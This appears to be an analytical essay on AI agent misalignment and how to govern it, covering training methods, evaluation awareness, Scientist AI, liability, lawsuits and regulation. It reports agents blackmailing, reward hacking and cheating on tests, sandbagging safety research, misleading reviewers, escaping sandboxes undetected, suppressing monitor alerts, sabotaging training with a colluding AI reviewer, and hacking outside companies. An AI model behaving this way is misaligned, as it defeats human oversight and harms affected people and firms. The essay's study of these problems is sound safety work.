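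The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment. Training on close copies of the test had a narrower effect. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is worse than an ordinary partial success because the developer loses a warning sign while much of the problem remains.

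Another method was to train the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning in that experiment used tasks meant to make the model harmless. Training the model on coding tasks with a grader that rewards cheating would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking there.

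OpenAI got a less encouraging result with a similar method. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. On more realistic tests of conversation and agent work, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The companies used different models and documents, so both results can be right. Later training may also matter. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models with identical later alignment training ended up with different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. Perhaps documents mainly affect what a model learns from later examples about values, and do little if later training concerns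 something else.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is more pessimistic. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This view is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes the methods that worked best on a particular set of tests, while Lindsey describes what usually happens.

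Anthropic says it has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Claude Mythos 5 was presumably trained with them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still went beyond the scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given it internet access.

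Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is a particular difficulty for a method that teaches models to reason about ethics, because a model that can explain why an action is wrong may also be able to explain why this case is different. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that in the British government's cheating tests, some models considered whether an action counted as cheating and then did it anyway. The five models' cheating rates did not track their capability, so developers can't expect the problem to fade as models become more capable.

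Developers are better at removing failures they can measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations, and found training that improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. But Sonnet 4.5 also had an excellent blackmail score. Less dramatic problems can be hard to measure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs whose reports falsely convince reviewers that they have accomplished something, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating.

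### Building a model without goals

If training keeps giving models unwanted goals, a developer could try to build a model with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a design, called "Scientist AI" because it would be built to understand the world without trying to change it.

The design has two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each is. The other answers questions by weighing the theories' predictions. Suppose a firm asks whether splitting a hotel bill would leave false records. One theory, with a probability of 20%, is that the firm's expense cap applies to each claim, which would make the chance of false records 5%. The other, with a probability of 80%, is that the cap applies to each night, which would make the chance 95%. The answer is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 95%, or 77%. The system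 is trained only to give accurate probabilities and has no preference about whether the firm splits the bill.

An ordinary language model first learns to continue text written by people with goals. Scientist AI would instead treat what people wrote as observations to explain, so it could learn when people lie without learning to lie itself.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a check on agents. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and the harness would block the action if the chance was above a limit. An estimate of 77% would be above almost any sensible limit, so the harness would block the bill-splitting.

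The main objection resembles Branwen's argument about tools. A buyer can ask the system which next step is most likely to get the hotel bill paid, and run it in a loop that carries out each answer. The combination then has a goal from the buyer's question and persists because of the loop. It would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would choose different steps if the expense software started penalizing split bills. A buyer who wanted speed could leave out the harm check.

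The design is still useful despite this objection. The combined system would pursue what the buyer asked for, whereas a model with a trained interest in its grader would bring that interest to every buyer. A firm that asked only for honest accounts would have less to fear. But someone who asked for the best way to maximise approved claims over ten years might receive a plan that included preventing a shutdown, because that could be the best plan. The design therefore addresses the model-centred worry about goals that nobody chose, but not the institution-centred worry about what people deliberately ask a system to do.

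The 2025 paper describes a design but no trained system, so it can't show whether Scientist AI would be as useful as ordinary models. The popularity of personal agents in 2026 suggests that many customers would want the agent loop. A developer could sell access only through its own service and require the harm check there, but this would restrict customers rather than change the model itself.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

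A developer that doubts its training can test a model and hold it back if the results are bad. This works only if the model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use well enough. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives reasons to doubt that. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

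An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could make the test almost useless. If an agent splits bills in 10% of real cases, but recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, testers will see it split bills in only 0.4% of cases (4% of 10%), a twenty-fifth of the real rate. If recognising a test doesn't change the agent's behaviour, they will see the true 10%. Testers therefore need to know both how common suspicion is and how it changes behaviour.

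Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of a test had affected a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company's published results give little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

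Unexpectedly, models that often reasoned about being in a test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. A model's view of the test's purpose may help explain this. If it thinks the test measures hacking skill, for example, it might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. Models that scored better in tests still tended to behave better in real use. Tests may therefore remain useful for choosing between models, such as those with very different cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker, even if they can't show how often a model will misbehave.

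Outside testers usually detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing this suspicion. Such models also need to write down less of their reasoning. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model with that ability could presumably work out that it was in a test without writing anything that revealed this.

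Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented being in a test but its output didn't mention it. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means. Testers who can only send a model questions can't use this method.

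Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report says a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce later monitoring. Redwood Research argues that companies have weak evidence for their confidence in their assessments. Some of that evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Success in these games doesn't establish that auditors would find a flaw that nobody had planted.

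More realistic tests should help. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them, with another model simulating the responses of any tools. Small inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still show a model that it is being tested, and each generation of models is better at noticing them. OpenAI also uses AI auditors to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacements for lost records, but an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe.

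### Whether safety is a property of the model

All these remedies assume that it makes sense to call a model safe or unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected that assumption in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document, as thousands of honest emails do. The harm comes from the document, which the attacker doesn't show the model. The model could reliably avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

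More training can't teach a model to tell a harmful request from an honest one when the request lacks the information that separates them. For example, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed where the harm would occur. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop a phishing attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also criticise rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation, since that amount doesn't indicate how people will use a model.

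Safety engineers have long judged machines in context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it needs to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. The robot's design and software alone don't determine which precautions it needs.

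The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is broader than its argument, which they limit mainly to misuse. They say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, and they accept that a model should always refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children.

The phishing argument is much weaker when an agent does harm that nobody requested. The agent that splits a hotel bill has seen the rejection and knows that it is submitting two claims for one stay. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face described the attack as arguably unauthorised. These agents had enough context to stop, and better dispositions would have helped. In other cases, the agent lacks context. The agent that deleted a shared file in Gray Swan's test, for example, might not have known that another team needed it. But unlike a model that writes a single email, an agent can often look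 for the missing information or ask someone. Whether it does so depends partly on its disposition, which developers can train.

The argument still applies when a criminal gives an agent one harmless-looking piece of a plan at a time. A well-meaning agent can't ask about a larger purpose if it has no reason to suspect one.

A more moderate position is that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that the model is sometimes the sensible place to intervene. In other cases it is better to change the harness or the conditions of use, and always favouring one of the three would lead to bad choices. This position seems right, and it conflicts less with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than the essay's title suggests, since they never claimed that work on models was useless.

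Their later preference for spending extra money on control rather than alignment keeps the essay's emphasis on outside defences. But it depends on those defences working against a capable agent that is trying to get past them, which isn't required of an email scanner. AISI tested this by asking models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64% of runs. It escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. About 16% of all runs therefore ended in an undetected escape (45% of the remaining 36%). Without any refusals, the same success rate would have raised that figure to 45%.

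The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so outside limits still have value. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. As these properties weaken, more of the protection has to come from the model's own dispositions.

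### Where only a change to the model helps

Permissions can't prevent harm when the harmful action needs the same access as the useful one. An agent allowed to send emails can send false ones, and an agent allowed to do research can do it badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did with some safety research. OpenAI could have taken the work away from Astra, but it couldn't have made Astra try harder by changing its permissions. A firm that needs an agent for work nobody can easily check needs a model that does such work honestly.

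The developer also has fewer options once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can then run the model in their own harness, without confirmation prompts or monitoring, and the developer can't close a user's account or withdraw the model. A company that keeps its weights private can review hundreds of requests from one account, which often reveals a purpose that no single request does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a notable advantage of closed models.

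Defences outside the model still protect potential victims, since an email scanner works whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose judging open models by the risk they add beyond what is already available. In 2024 they considered this added risk low for finding software weaknesses but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. Their judgement about software weaknesses probably needs revising now that agents can break into a company's systems without being told to.

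When a user controls both the weights and the harness, the developer can restrain the agent only through the model itself. That restraint may not last, because the user can remove the model's refusals with further training. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training should be harder to reverse, since the user would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. This could work for a specialised subject, such as making a pathogen more contagious, but it is much less practical for planning and programming, which an agent needs for honest work as well as for an attack. A developer worried about those abilities has to decide whether to release the weights at all.

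## Interventions aimed at companies, deployers and markets

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer restrain whoever runs the model, but people the model harms can still sue. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, lets lawmakers influence a firm without knowing much about its technology. How well it works depends on who brings a claim, what they can prove and how much the firm can pay.

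### How liability changes a firm's choices

Suppose the expense firm's agent has a 5% chance each year of disrupting a hotel's computers while booking travel, which would cost the hotel $100,000. A checking program that costs $2,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The program would save the hotel an average of $4,000 a year, but a firm that never pays for such damage has no financial reason to buy it. If the firm has to compensate the hotel, the program saves the firm more than it costs.

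Under *negligence*, the firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays however careful it was. Either rule would lead the firm to buy the program, provided courts regard it as part of reasonable care. The rules differ over who bears the remaining 1% chance of harm, which costs the hotel $1,000 a year on average. Suppose using the agent instead of a clerk saves the firm $2,500 a year. Under negligence, the firm is $500 better off after paying for the program, so it uses the agent. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining harm, which leaves it $500 worse off, so it goes back to the clerk. That is the better result if the firm gets all the benefit, but if other people benefit too, strict liability might prevent a useful deployment.

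Negligence also requires a court to decide what a careful firm would have done. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports that AI companies worry about the lack of agreement on what counts as responsible behaviour. Courts could make this easier by letting a jury infer carelessness whenever an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. If an agent broke into a company's computers, the company would then not have to find the mistake in the developer's training or testing.

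### Blaming the AI in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a claim against the airline without learning how its chatbot worked. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could fly first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the site that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

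The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's description of an argument that the airline never explained, though news reports later attributed them to Air Canada. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

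The same reasoning would make the expense firm responsible for its false records, whether the model or the missing confirmation step caused them. But the airline case was easy because the airline had a commercial relationship with the passenger and the false statement was on its own website. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and few passengers would pursue C$650 for more than a year. If one misled passenger in twenty sued, the airline would pay for about 5% of the harm, and correcting the chatbot might cost it more than that.

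Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (Assembly Bill 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had won with that argument. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was mainly concerned about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

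Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the draft as excluding all evidence about how an AI had behaved. The final law stops defendants from blaming the AI but lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The expense firm could not argue that its agent split the bill on its own initiative, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the split, or that the developer's training was mostly to blame. The law doesn't favour either the model-centred or the institution-centred view, because it leaves open whether the developer or the deployer is responsible.

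The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets some victims claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and they must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective.

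This makes it much easier to explain an opaque model to a judge. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Neither Hugging Face nor a hotel company could use the directive to recover the cost of an intrusion.

### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that an unlikely coalition formed after the summer's intrusions around the idea that AI companies should be legally responsible for what their systems do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were possible targets. Scarcella and Merken (2026) report in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that Anthropic's models had broken into three companies. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection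 and product-liability law can provide much of what is needed to hold companies liable. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

On September 29 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The group relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's laws against unauthorised computer access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that the agents "knowingly" broke in and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. Assembly Bill 316 helps the group by preventing OpenAI from blaming the agents. But the bill doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI had the necessary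 knowledge, which will be harder to prove because OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and access to an Australian government healthcare database. Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the July attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

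Bonta's remark sounds like the institution-centred view, and OpenAI's reply is closer to the model-centred one. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI trained dangerous models that ignore instructions, cheat and try to deceive monitors, as the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His case doesn't depend on which view is right, because OpenAI decided what to train and how to test it either way. OpenAI's reply is a weak defence, since a risk that the whole industry takes can still be unreasonable, but it is a better argument for rules that apply to every company.

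All of these plaintiffs want courts to change how AI companies work, though none of them is the company that the agents broke into. The founder of LASST hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change its development processes. In September, Florida's attorney general went further and asked for a temporary halt to OpenAI's development of its technology. The plaintiffs are asking judges to do much of a regulator's work without a regulator's staff or technical knowledge.

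California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint refers to more than 80 times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect the company's decisions. The court could count far more violations, and the loss of profits or an order to change its testing could cost OpenAI much more. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

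### Harm too large for a firm to pay for

Even a court that always found the responsible firm could not make it pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces expected harm by $500 million, so it is worth its cost to society. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only 0.5% of that, or $50 million. The developer would therefore not spend $300 million on it.

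The developer would need $60 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Anthropic might be rich enough after its share sale, but most developers are not. A larger disaster widens the gap between what the precaution saves society and what it saves the developer. If the harm were $1 trillion, the precaution would save society an expected $5 billion but the smaller developer still only $50 million.

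A government could require the developer to insure itself for more than $60 billion. Taking the precaution would then lower the premium by over $300 million, assuming the insurer could verify the precaution and pay such a claim. Or the government could fine the developer for not taking the precaution, whether or not a disaster followed. A fine of more than $250 million would be enough if the regulator always noticed, and more than $500 million if it noticed half the time. The developer could afford such a fine even though it could never pay for the disaster. But the regulator would have to know which precaution to require, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

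Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers. Suppose a test would reveal whether a model tends to attack outside systems. If the developer runs it, gets a worrying result and continues anyway, a future plaintiff can use the result to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Without the test, the plaintiff has less evidence. This is a serious drawback when the public learns about many risks only because developers investigate them.

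Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures. The company itself told his office about the 80 incidents, and he also cites its published finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Prosecutors can't be expected to ignore such admissions, but other developers may conclude that OpenAI would have been better off investigating less. A legal duty to test and report would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant.

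### Consequences that do not reach the agent

Liability also falls on the firm rather than on the component that chooses the action. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*. His example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that reveals an error. A human scientist would know that such a shortcut could end their career, but the agent has no career, so that risk cannot deter it.

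Kolt made a similar point about fines and dismissal, but DeBardeleben is more interested in what happens before the harm. Engineers can retrain an agent or take away its tools afterwards, but he considers this repair rather than accountability, because the agent had nothing to lose. He also thinks giving agents something to lose would be risky. An agent that valued its continued operation might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

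One objection is that nobody holds an aircraft's autopilot accountable either, and liability for manufacturers and airlines seems to work. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but answers that a firm's liability prevents harm only when the firm turns it into controls on the agent, such as narrow permissions, independent approval and a way to undo changes. This seems right, though AI agents differ less from people than he suggests, since o3's behaviour also depended on the rewards it expected. But a deployer that a court orders to pay can't set those rewards, and can usually change only the harness.

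### Models, uses or companies

Lawmakers who want to prevent harm must decide who has to follow the rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan compare regulating certain models, certain uses of AI, and certain companies. They recommend focusing on companies to address the risks of the most advanced AI. Ball has since become a vice president at OpenAI, one of the companies such rules would cover.

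One example of a model-based rule is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its supporters used the amount of computing as a rough sign of how dangerous a model could be. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning and by spending more time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and was almost certainly below the threshold. The threshold is also hard to apply, because it isn't clear whether a developer should count computing used in failed training runs or to produce artificial training data. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever answer kept them below it.

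A rule could refer to dangerous behaviour instead of computing power, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for the behaviour. Some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or run hundreds of small models that together are more dangerous than one large one.

A Texas bill, HB 1709, shows the problems with regulating how AI is used. It would have required businesses to assess any AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking or opportunities such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's software decides who sees the advertisement. Rules like this can burden many harmless activities and still miss the dangers that begin in training. The expense firm, for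 example, could not tell from an ordinary purchase that its model had learned to deceive people who check its work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They don't specify the requirements, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear power stations. They compare this with bank regulation because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A regulator can approve a drug once because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing itself badly.

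Regulating companies also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. A model-based rule might require a developer to report each new release, and the developer could argue that a retrained model was only an update. A company-based rule would instead require regular reports on dangerous abilities in any model the developer was training, storing or using. It would also have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

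One objection to a spending threshold is that a developer could split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms could try this that it would be easy to notice. Another objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to models from much smaller firms, which the threshold would miss. They admit that they have no very good solution to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they think special rules for the largest developers would still be necessary.

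A company-based rule would also not cover the expense firm, which spends nothing on AI research. The rule could make the developer of the firm's model test for dishonesty, but nobody would have to ask the firm why it had switched off confirmation prompts. According to The Argument, Meta raised a related objection to SB 1047, saying that many different parties build AI systems, so the company that released a model should not necessarily be responsible for its behaviour. The Argument accepts this for a user who retrains a model to misuse it, but replies that nearly everybody uses AI through a product that its developer fully controls. That is truer of chatbots than of agents, since deployers usually choose an agent's tools and permissions.

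### What current rules target

Most of the newest American rules target companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes New York's law and compares it with California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers Illinois's SB 315. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reports its first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

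| Rule | What it targets | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above a computing threshold, with more duties for large companies | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
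| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Uses of AI, and general-purpose models | Bans on some uses, safety requirements for high-risk ones, separate duties for model developers | In stages since 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies that agreed to it | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By December 31, 2026 |

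California's law combines model-based and company-based regulation. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and places the heaviest duties only on those whose revenue also exceeds $500 million. The duties concern the company's conduct as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible step towards a purely company-based rule, although it keeps the problems of counting computation.

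The European law originally focused on uses of AI. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the 2021 proposal followed the familiar approach of product safety law, and that lawmakers added requirements for generative AI late, after the release of ChatGPT. As a result, an agent that screens job applicants falls under the high-risk rules, while the model inside it may fall under separate ones. This is the only law in the table that gives many deployers their own duties. But an ordinary expense agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the firm could still switch off its confirmation prompts.

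The American rules mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. This gives governments and the public information they would otherwise lack, and it partly offsets the incentive that liability creates to avoid finding out about risks. But disclosure rules give a developer much less reason to pay for an expensive precaution. New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million, while the $10 billion developer in the earlier example would spend $300 million on safety only if it expected a fine of more than $250 million. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so duties to publish and report were not enough to prevent the attack. Independent audits might do more. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's testing in June could have asked why its monitors were not watching the cybersecurity tests.

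That depends on who the auditors are and what they check. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" to supply auditors. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It would then license several private firms to devise technical requirements that achieve this outcome, and each AI company would have to choose one of these firms as its regulator. The private regulators could pay for expertise that governments lack. But like auditors who want to keep their clients, they would have a reason to be lenient, so the scheme would depend on the government testing their methods and withdrawing licences.

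### Registration and identity

Hadfield proposes that governments require autonomous agents to have a public, durable identity linked to a person or company that answers for them. A hotel could then find out who is behind an agent that has just booked 80 rooms, which it can't do through rules for developers. She compares this with company registration. A business has to register a name, an address and someone who will accept legal papers, so that a customer can sue it without tracking down its shareholders.

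If the hotel's software had to check an agent's registration before accepting a booking, and the registration identified the expense firm, the hotel would know whom to sue. If the agent repeatedly broke the rules, a regulator could suspend its registration, and every business that checked would stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a kind of off-switch. The agent would lose its usefulness even if its owner refused to turn it off. This works because other businesses have to check the registration, much as employers have to confirm that a new employee may legally work.

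Hadfield also thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and be sued directly, as companies can. She notes that they would then need assets or insurance. Otherwise their victims could not collect full damages, which is the same problem as with the developer facing a $100 billion disaster, but much worse. A victim who won a case against an uninsured agent that owned $1,000 could collect at most $1,000.

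Registration would help most where an agent needs another party to cooperate, such as when it makes a contract or a payment. It would not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because an intruder using stolen credentials doesn't present its own. It also would not have stopped the expense agent from splitting the hotel bill inside its own firm's software.

In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues also proposed a register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested each one and what risks they knew of, and businesses could buy only registered models. When Hadfield wrote her paper, the United States had no register specifically for AI, though China had registers for algorithms and chatbots. New York has since opened one under the RAISE Act, but it lists large developers rather than models or agents, so it doesn't test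 her proposal for agents.

### Approval at the point of action

A firm could also let an agent plan freely but not carry out risky actions by itself. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) takes this idea from professions such as medicine. Before supplying a controlled drug, a pharmacist checks that the doctor has a valid licence and that the prescription is in order, but doesn't examine the doctor's reasoning.

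In this scheme, before an agent can release new software, it must declare the action to a separate program, the hub. The hub gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence required. The agent collects signed statements from independent services. One confirms that the software passed its tests, another that two people approved the code, and a third that a security scan found no serious weaknesses. Each statement includes the request number and an expiry time, which prevent the agent from reusing old evidence, and any change to a statement invalidates its signature. The hub checks the statements against fixed rules, and only if they pass does it perform the action or give the agent limited permission to do so. It records every decision in a log that reveals any later change.

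This protects against an agent that lies about having run the tests, because the agent never vouches for itself. DeBardeleben similarly recommends that whatever proposes an action should not be its only reviewer, and he warns that a second AI may not be independent. In a simulated experiment at Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to, and the AI reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. A service that only reports whether software passed its tests can't be swayed by such an objection, although it can still be wrong.

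The main weakness, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, is that an agent can divide a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. In the split hotel bill, for example, each claim has a genuine receipt and is below the cap, so a rule that examined one claim at a time would approve both. To prevent this, the firm would have to think in advance to require a statement that no other claim covered the same room on the same night. The scheme also covers only the actions an organisation has classed as risky, and collecting statements takes too much time for routine work.

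Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype but reports no experiment on whether the scheme reduces harm. A useful test would compare agents with and without the hub on tasks they could finish faster by cheating, and would include harmful plans in which each step is permitted. It would also measure how much the checks delayed honest work, because firms would probably switch them off if the delays were too great, as the expense firm did with its prompts.

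### Institutions for many agents

Checks on single actions may miss harm that comes from many agents working together, as OpenAI's checks did in July. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that researchers should study the rules under which agents interact as carefully as the agents themselves.

Törnberg's November 2026 paper draws on research into how communities share resources and how scientists correct one another's mistakes. Some of its seven principles concern cooperation, such as linking agents' benefits to their contributions. Others separate conflicting roles, keep judgements independent, and let people challenge decisions and correct errors. People must also decide what the agents are for and which risks are acceptable, and must be able to revise rules that have unexpected effects.

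Human arrangements often can't be copied directly because they rely on reputation. A scientist who writes careless reviews may lose the respect of colleagues, but someone can delete a careless AI reviewer and start another under a new name. Törnberg would therefore hold the person or organisation operating the agents accountable. Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence than agreement among people, because ten reviewers running on the same model may all make the same mistake. An institution should therefore choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models.

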